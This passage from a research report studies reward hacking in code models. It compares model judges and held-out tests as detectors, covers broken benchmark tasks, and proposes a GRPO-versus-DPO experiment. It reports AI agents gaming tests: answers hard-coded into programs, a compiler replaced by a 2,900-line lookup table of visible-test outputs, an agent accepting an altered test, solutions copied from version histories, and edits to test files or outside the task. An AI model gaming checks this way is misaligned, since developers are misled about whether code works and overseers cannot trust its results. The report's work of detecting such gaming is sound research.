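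TRACE works by cutting a model's reasoning short, so it needs some reasoning to work with, and one model in the "else" experiment had stopped writing any. If the starting model already games the tests, the threshold is too high and the method misses cases of gaming. A model that habitually keeps reasoning after it has found an honest answer will be wrongly flagged. The planted loopholes were also much simpler than a weak test suite, so these results may not carry over to programs like B.

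### Reading the program

A person who reads the two programs can tell them apart in seconds, because A contains a loop with a wrong limit and B contains a list of answers. Language models can do this too, at least when the program is short and the gaming is obvious.

*EvilGenie* gave coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder with the tests and the script that runs them. Gabor and colleagues held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On the 145 problems with sound tests, two of the seven judges they tried, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet, agreed with the human reviewers every time. GPT-5 made one mistake, flagging a legitimate program because it had an adjustable parameter. These results rest on only 12 cases of reward hacking, and the reviewers read mainly the programs that some automatic method had already flagged, so gaming that every method missed would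 not show up as an error.

The held-out tests added little to this. Three agents wrote 435 programs for the 145 sound problems, and only nine passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Two contained hard-coded answers. Three, like the program that calls every odd number prime, used a heuristic, such as searching only the range where the tested answers lie. The other four were honest attempts, but three were too slow and one missed an edge case. Three more heuristic programs passed both the visible and held-out tests.

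On the nine problems with faulty or arbitrary tests, however, five more programs passed only the visible tests, and all five were reward hacks. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote answers into its programs on four of these nine problems, compared with one of the 145 problems with sound tests. If the tests reject correct programs, an honest solution may be unable to pass.

Judges do less well on larger programs. The model judges that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where a solution can involve several files. In one case, the task was to make database software use its new option names instead of the outdated ones. The altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 complied, and the judge accepted its explanation that this preserved backward compatibility.

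Judges also do better when they can compare attempts. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, built a set of 517 artificial coding sessions, 249 of them honest. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single sessions and 63% when it saw several together. Each percentage is the average of two F1 scores, one for cheating sessions and one for honest ones, not the share of cheats caught. A judge that called every session honest would score about 33%, so 45% is poor. The people who checked the sessions sometimes disagreed about whether a session contained a hack. Their kappa was 0.78, near the top of the range for the Countdown-Code judge.

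The judges often blamed a worthless program on poor engineering, mistaking test gaming for an honest bug. They also tended to clear a session if the user had accepted the result. Comparing sessions helped them more when most of the sessions were honest. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, because once GRPO has made gaming common, most of the programs in a group may look like gaming, and a judge comparing them would see the honest bug as the exception.

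### Tests that combine features

Suppose the task also asks for a function that adds up the primes below a given number, and a held-out test uses both functions to add up the primes below 10. The correct sum is 17. A gives 44 because it also treats 4, 6, 8 and 9 as prime, and B gives 9. Both programs fail this combined test, so failing it doesn't distinguish between them.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured such failures in large programs. Coding agents had to build 30 complete systems, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked single features, and the held-out tests checked features in combination. In the SQL database task, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out query could require all three. The specification called for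 the combinations, and a reference program passed every test. The gap here is the share of visible tests a program passes minus the share of held-out tests it passes.

Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the task. According to the abstract, it grew by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper gives about 27 points. This is the growth in the gap's 90th percentile, so it describes the worst runs, not the typical one. Size, which the researchers took from the reference program, accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

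One of the largest gaps came from clear gaming. An agent that had to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

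Most of the gaps did not come from gaming. In the SQL task, agents often wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts did not share information about columns and tables. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate and that deliberate exploits were rare overall, though they call the whole difference a "reward hacking gap". This report counts the SQL program's failure as a large-scale honest bug.

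Adding combined tests to the visible suite had mixed effects. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but there were only 11 held-out tests, so this is a change of about three tests. On the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points. If the gap had come mainly from agents exploiting what the visible tests left out, the added tests should have narrowed it more consistently. Some of the combinations were probably hard to get right.

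Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision without using their tests. It had a gap of 14.5 points, nearly all of it from accepting invalid programs. Its developers had relied on a suite that contained only valid programs, an oversight like testing a primality function only on 2, 7, 12 and 20.

*EvilGenie* and *SpecBench* reach seemingly different conclusions about the value of held-out tests because they measured different things. The *EvilGenie* programs were short enough to read in full, and the held-out tests were a random sample from the same suite as the visible ones, so an honest program that passed the visible tests would usually pass the others too. The *SpecBench* programs ran to thousands of lines, and the held-out tests checked requirements that no visible test covered. The SQL program fails almost two thirds of its held-out tests,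 yet a perfect judge would find no gaming in it. Judges are therefore better for counting test gaming, but held-out tests are still necessary for counting accepted errors. If reinforcement learning widened a *SpecBench* gap more than DPO did, that could be because the models had learned to build one feature at a time, and someone would have to read the programs to find out.

### When the held-out tests are wrong

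All of this assumes that a program that fails a held-out test is incorrect. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Models have to add features to real software projects, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation that July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

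OpenAI describes four kinds of fault, any of which could affect the primality task. The tests would be too strict if they accepted only the value True and rejected a program that returned 1. The description would be incomplete if a hidden test required an error message for negative numbers that the description never mentioned. It would be misleading if it called 1 a prime but a test required False. These three faults can make the tests reject a program that follows the description. The fourth, low coverage, instead lets incomplete programs pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%, so not all of the 30% would inflate a test gap.

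A broken task doesn't necessarily reject every correct program. The best models now pass 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of those tasks are broken, these models must pass at least a third of the broken ones.

Solutions that a model did not work out for itself can also pass hidden tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. Like a memorised solution, a copied one does not widen the gap between visible-test and held-out performance.

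The effect of faulty tests on the gap can be written as an extension of the earlier formula. Let v be the visible pass rate and q the accepted-error share. Let m be the fraction of accepted errors that the held-out tests miss, and f the fraction of correct programs that they reject. If no program passes only the held-out tests, then

$$\text{measured gap} = v\,\bigl[q(1-m) + (1-q)f\bigr].$$

In the earlier example, v was 90%, q was 10% and the gap was 9 points. If the held-out tests still catch every accepted error but also reject 20% of correct programs, the gap grows to 25 points even though the programs haven't changed. Correct programs now make up most of the gap.

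False rejections by the held-out tests can also create a difference between two training methods. Suppose that out of every 100 programs, a model trained with GRPO writes 80 correct ones and a model trained with DPO writes 60, and each also writes 5 incorrect ones that pass the visible tests. With accurate held-out tests, both models have a gap of 5 points. If the held-out tests reject 20% of correct programs, the gaps become 21 and 17 points, and GRPO appears more harmful only because its model solved more problems. Reading a sample of the rejected programs would expose the mistake, as Zhang's audit did for the extra MBPP tests.

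## What experiment would settle the comparison?

None of the studies described so far trained one code model with GRPO and another with DPO on the same visible tests, then ran stronger tests on both models' programs. The design below, which is this report's own proposal, does this and is meant to show whether any difference comes from the loss, fresh sampling or more training.

### Four arms from one checkpoint

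Every model starts from the same checkpoint, which should already answer in the expected format, so that training gains don't come from formatting. All arms use the same problems and visible tests, and all count a program as passing only if it passes every visible test. Leaving out partial credit seems to lose little, since it gave Li and colleagues no dependable gain.

| Arm | Source of the training programs | What the model learns from |
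|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Starting model | Passing programs only |
| Offline DPO | Starting model | Pairs of a passing and a failing program |
| Online DPO | Current model | Pairs of a passing and a failing program |
| GRPO | Current model | All programs in a group, through their advantages |

Offline and online DPO have the same loss, so comparing them isolates fresh sampling. Online DPO and GRPO both learn from fresh programs, so comparing those two isolates the loss. The full difference between GRPO and offline DPO is the sum of the two:

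$$\text{gap}_{\text{GRPO}} - \text{gap}_{\text{offline}} = (\text{gap}_{\text{GRPO}} - \text{gap}_{\text{online}}) + (\text{gap}_{\text{online}} - \text{gap}_{\text{offline}}).$$

The supervised arm shows how much the gap grows when a model only imitates programs that the tests accepted.

Lanchantin and colleagues used almost the same arms for mathematics, apart from the supervised one. Online DPO normally takes one pair per problem, whereas GRPO learns from the whole group. They found that pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one and averaging the losses made no substantial difference to online DPO's performance. Using that version here would train both methods on the same programs. They also found that answers were more likely to become extremely short when the reference model stayed fixed during online DPO, so researchers running the code experiment should update it along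 with the model that writes the programs.

Each arm also needs the same amount of tuning. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, plain PPO performed worse than iterative DPO until they tuned it. Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO runs sometimes diverged suddenly, but did so less often after they changed an optimiser setting. The researchers should choose settings by the visible-test score on separate problems, because choosing them by the held-out tests would make those tests part of training.

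### Making the tests weaker in steps

The design varies the number of visible tests, whether the model can read them, and whether the environment contains a shortcut. All combinations of two levels each would make eight conditions, or 32 with four arms. Four conditions are enough for a start, if each adds one weakness to the one before:

1. Thirty visible tests that determine the reward but that the model can't read.
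2. Three such tests, drawn at random from the thirty.
3. The same three tests, printed in the task description.
4. The same three tests, in a file that the model can also edit.

The held-out suite stays the same throughout and shares no tests with the visible suites. In the last condition, a program's visible result is the one that earned the reward, even if the model edited the test file. The researchers should also record the result with the original file restored.

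The offline dataset may contain no examples of the shortcut. To show how much this matters, an extra arm would train a DPO model on a fixed set of pairs built from programs that a GRPO run has already written. If this model learns the shortcut and the ordinary offline model doesn't, the ordinary model lacked examples, and a model that has examples can learn the shortcut without training on its own current samples.

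### The quantity to estimate

The main quantity is the change in the test gap under GRPO minus the change under DPO. Because both models start from the same checkpoint, this equals the difference between their final gaps. The researchers still need to measure the starting gap to tell whether either method widened the gap or both narrowed it.

They should report two other numbers with it. The accepted-error share measures how far a developer can trust a program that passes. The rate of confirmed gaming is the percentage of all sampled programs in which human readers find test gaming without knowing which arm wrote the program. These labels have to come from outside training because, as Moya and colleagues proved, no one can tell from the training record which accepted programs are wrong. The readers should also see some programs that passed every test, since a program that games the tests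 can still pass the held-out suite.

A program should count as passing the held-out tests only if it also passes the visible ones, as in the official EvalPlus score. The gap is then the percentage of programs that pass only the visible tests. The researchers should measure it separately on the training problems and on new ones. Memorising expected answers will widen the gap on the training problems but not on new ones, where those answers don't help the model pass even the visible tests. Careless programming should widen the gap on both.

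### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the base model passes the visible tests on 40% of attempts and the held-out tests on 36%. The final GRPO model scores 70% and 58%, and the final offline DPO model scores 50% and 44%. The researchers also saved earlier checkpoints of the GRPO run. One matches the final DPO model's visible-test score, and another matches its KL divergence from the base model.

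| Model | Visible | Held-out | Gap | Change in gap | Accepted-error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40% | 36% | 4 | – | 10.0% |
| DPO, final | 50% | 44% | 6 | +2 | 12.0% |
| GRPO, same visible score as DPO | 50% | 44% | 6 | +2 | 12.0% |
| GRPO, same KL divergence as DPO | 60% | 51% | 9 | +5 | 15.0% |
| GRPO, final | 70% | 58% | 12 | +8 | 17.1% |

The gap between visible-test and held-out performance grows by 8 points under GRPO and by 2 under DPO, so the main quantity, the difference between these increases, is 6 points. The difference is 3 points when the models are compared at equal KL divergence and zero when they are compared at equal visible-test scores.

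These results don't conflict. The two models are equally reliable at a visible score of 50%, and the wider gap appears only as GRPO training continues past that point. The final GRPO model has a visible score of 70% and a gap of 12 points. The gap would have been 7 points if the accepted-error share had stayed at the base model's 10%, and the other 5 points come from the rise in that share to 17.1%. The final GRPO model still solves more problems correctly than the DPO model, 58% against 44%.

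The example doesn't show how large DPO's gap would be at a visible score of 70%, because the DPO model never reached that score. The gap might also be 12 points. The researchers should therefore continue the DPO runs until the visible score stops rising, and compare the methods over the whole range of visible scores that both reach.

### What should be equal?

When two models have equal visible-test scores, any difference in their gaps comes from the share of passing programs that are wrong. Comparing models at equal scores can therefore show whether that share is higher with one training method. But the two models may pass on different problems, and one may have trained far longer to reach the same score.

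Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence shows how much each widens the gap for a given amount of movement away from the starting model. This matters if developers limit the divergence to keep other abilities intact. The comparison doesn't show whether the movement was useful, since learning an algorithm and learning to list answers can raise the divergence equally. The researchers must also generate new programs from every trained model to measure the divergence. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked the randomness of their models' word choices on the answers used for training. Offline DPO used old answers, so they couldn't tell whether the model it trained had become less varied.

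Giving both methods equal compute shows what a developer would get in practice from a fixed compute budget, provided the researchers count the compute used to write and test the programs as well as to update the model. Offline DPO may use up its pairs long before the budget runs out. The researchers should decide before the experiment whether they will then generate more pairs from the starting model or make more passes through the same ones, because the choice could change the result.

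Matching checkpoints on a noisy visible-test score biases the measured gap. Suppose the researchers pick the GRPO checkpoint that scores 50% on the visible tests, then calculate the gap from the same programs. If the score was high by luck, the gap will be too large. They should choose the checkpoint with one set of sampled programs and measure the gap with another.

All three comparisons need the whole training curve, because a final score can hide what happened before it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning runs, describes a run in which the reward was still rising at step 1,302 while accuracy fell. The researchers should save checkpoints at fixed intervals and plot the visible score, the held-out score, the accepted-error share and confirmed gaming at each checkpoint. Plotting the gap against the visible score would be especially useful, because two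 methods with the same effect would follow the same line even if one moved along it faster.

Even if one model's training curve stays above the other's at every step, the benchmark may just happen to suit that model. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a training curve uses the same problems at every step, so it shows the random variation in a model's answers but not the luck involved in choosing those problems.

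### How many problems?

The sampling unit should be the problem, because sixteen programs for one problem tell us much less than one program for each of sixteen problems. If a model has a gap of 8% and writes one program per problem, the standard error of the gap on HumanEval's 164 problems is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{164}} \approx 0.021,$$

or about 2.1 points. The 95% interval for that single gap runs from about 4 to 12 points, so HumanEval alone can't reveal a 2-point difference between two models this way.

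Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of problems needed. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d, it becomes

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(B + W/K)}{d^2}.$$

B is the variance across problems of the true difference between the two models. W is the variance among programs for the same problem, summed over both models, and K is the number of programs per problem. 7.85 is about (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the two chosen probabilities.

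For a 2-point difference, suppose the gaps are 8% and 6%. With one program per problem, the variances are 0.074 and 0.056, which sum to 0.130. Suppose also that half of each variance comes from differences between problems and half from random variation among programs, so W is 0.065. Suppose the two models' error rates on the same problems have a correlation of 0.8, because weak tests are likely to pass wrong programs from both. B is then about 0.0135.

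| Evaluation | Total variance | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different problems for each model, one program each | 0.130 | 2,550 per model |
| Same problems, one program per model | 0.078 | 1,540 |
| Same problems, 16 programs per model | 0.018 | 345 |

These numbers depend on the assumed correlation and on how the variance divides, so a pilot experiment should estimate both. Wang found that on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models on the same problems was about equal to the variance of one model's score. As a rough check, this rule gives 1,440 problems for an 8% gap with one program per problem, close to the 1,540 in the table. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ have 542 tasks in total, which would be enough only with many programs per task.

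Of the steps that need no extra training, the paired comparison does the most to make small differences detectable. For two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, Wang calculates that a difference must reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores which problems each model solved. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints also makes differences easier to detect. In one comparison of two training runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

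The researchers should treat problems from the same contest or template as a unit, because counting related problems as independent could make the standard error too small. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that this mistake made the standard error about three times too small. The researchers should also avoid lowering the temperature to make scores vary less between samples. A lower temperature makes the model choose its most likely words more often, so rare gaming could disappear from the scores too. Miller advises against changing the temperature for this purpose.

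### How many training runs?

The problem-level interval indicates how far the result would carry over to other problems for these particular trained models, but not what would happen if someone retrained them. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows why this matters, in a comparison of GRPO with a modified version on AIME mathematics problems.

| Training seed | GRPO pass@1 | Modified GRPO pass@1 | Difference |
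|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4% | 8.3% | −0.1 |
| 42 | 7.6% | 8.6% | +1.0 |
| 123 | 8.7% | 8.2% | −0.5 |

The modified version had a higher pass@1 only with seed 42, which was the main experiment, but it had a higher pass@256 with all three seeds. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) recommends reporting both problem-by-problem statistics and results from several seeds.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the gap varies from run to run, which nobody has measured for DPO on weak tests. In *DAGent* (2026), which trained search agents from Qwen3-8B, the standard deviation of scores over three seeds stayed below 1.6 points. If the gap's standard deviation were 1.6 points, detecting a 2-point difference would take about ten runs per arm, even with unlimited problems. If it were 5 points, it would take 98 per arm.

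With 345 problems and ten runs per arm, the variation between problems and the variation between runs each contribute a standard error of about 0.7 points. The combined standard error is about 1.0, which reduces the chance of detecting a 2-point difference from 80% to about 50%. Doubling both, to 690 problems and 20 runs per arm, brings it back to 80%. These estimates are slightly pessimistic, because using programs from many runs also averages out more of the random variation. The researchers can get an interval that includes both sources by repeatedly resampling the runs and the problems, while keeping every arm's results on a given problem together.

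Twenty GRPO runs as long as the one by Li and colleagues would generate almost 16 million programs for a single condition. Detecting a 6-point difference, like the one in the invented example, would take about a ninth as many problems and runs if the variances stayed the same, which is 77 problems and three runs. But three runs are too few to estimate how much runs vary. A reasonable first experiment would use five to ten runs with a small model and aim to detect differences of 4 points or more.

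For the editable-test condition, counting the runs that learn the shortcut would be more informative than averaging the gap. In the HACKTRACE replication, the final gap ranged from 0 to 98 points across ten seeds, so an average describes hardly any of the runs. If one method leads to the shortcut in 70% of runs and another in 20%, telling them apart takes roughly 18 runs per arm.

Four arms give six pairs, and testing each pair under four conditions gives 24 comparisons, at least one of which is likely to look significant by chance. The researchers should name the two comparisons that isolate sampling and loss as the main ones before they start, and correct the rest for multiple comparisons. *evalci* (2026), an open Python library for comparing language models, can make this correction and also calculate clustered standard errors and the number of problems needed.

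### Which results would favour which answer?

| Result | Answer it favours |
|---|---|
| At equal visible scores, GRPO has a wider gap than either DPO arm | Reinforcement learning has a larger effect, through its loss |
| At equal visible scores, GRPO and online DPO have similar gaps, both wider than offline DPO's | Online sampling widens the gap under either loss |
| The gap grows by a similar amount in all four arms, and more with three visible tests than with thirty | Weak tests are enough to widen the gap, whatever the method |
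| GRPO has a wider gap at equal compute but not at equal visible scores | GRPO gets further in training, and the gap grows with the visible score |
| The gap hardly changes in any arm, even with three visible tests | Neither method widens the gap in this setting |

The earlier theory predicts similar accepted-error shares for online DPO and GRPO, but both could end with narrower gaps than offline DPO. That would be evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning does more harm, provided their visible-test scores hadn't also fallen.

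To conclude that two methods have the same effect, researchers should decide in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, then show that the difference falls within that limit. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, since a small experiment would usually find none. If the limit is 2 points, the whole 95% interval for the difference must lie between −2 and +2. When the true difference is zero, showing this with 80% probability takes about a third more data than detecting a 2-point difference.

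The answer could also differ between conditions. For example, online training might matter only when the model can edit the tests, because otherwise there is no rare shortcut to find. The rate of confirmed gaming would help explain such a result. If GRPO has a wider gap but no higher rate of gaming, the extra wrong solutions that pass the visible tests are mostly ordinary bugs, and protecting the test file would do little to reduce them.

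One starting model isn't enough for a general answer, because only two of the eight models in the Countdown-Code experiments cheated without bad examples when given the same loophole. The researchers should repeat at least the main condition with a model from another family. They should also report the results by difficulty, since Gabor and colleagues warn that gaming may shift to harder tasks as models improve, rather than decline.

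### Parts that already exist

Jiang, Li and colleagues built the closest existing setup for code. They trained Qwen3-8B with 8 to 16 seeds in most settings and evaluated it every 20 steps. Each problem has visible tests and 12 hidden cases, and the setup has versions with read-only and editable tests. They trained only with GRPO, and their 60 evaluation problems are enough to detect a very large gap but not a difference of a few points.

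Their preprint describes a release of 173,561 labelled attempts by the untrained model but gives only a placeholder for the repository's address. About 76,000 of these come from training problems with read-only tests, so other researchers could build offline DPO pairs from them without generating any programs. This would be a severe test of DPO because, with read-only tests, 40.6% of the attempts passed the visible tests but only 24.3% did so honestly, so around 40% of the passing programs were cheats. Most of this cheating probably comes from the permissive prompt described earlier. For a more realistic comparison, researchers would have to collect new attempts with a stricter prompt.

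The Countdown-Code task by Khalifa and colleagues would suit the editable-test condition because it has an exact check of correctness, so nobody has to read programs to confirm the gaming. It could serve as a low-effort pilot before the experiment on real programming problems.

*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) also tested DPO and GRPO in the same environment, evaluating coding agents on 48 tasks. It measured unnecessary test runs and edits outside the task, not the gap between visible-test and held-out performance. One DPO model learned from pairs that discouraged unnecessary test runs. On tasks with an explicit limit, its repeat runs of the target test fell from 14 to 1, but its edits outside the task, which none of the pairs addressed, rose from 7 to 14. The counts are small, but they are a reason to look for kinds of gaming that the DPO pairs don't cover.
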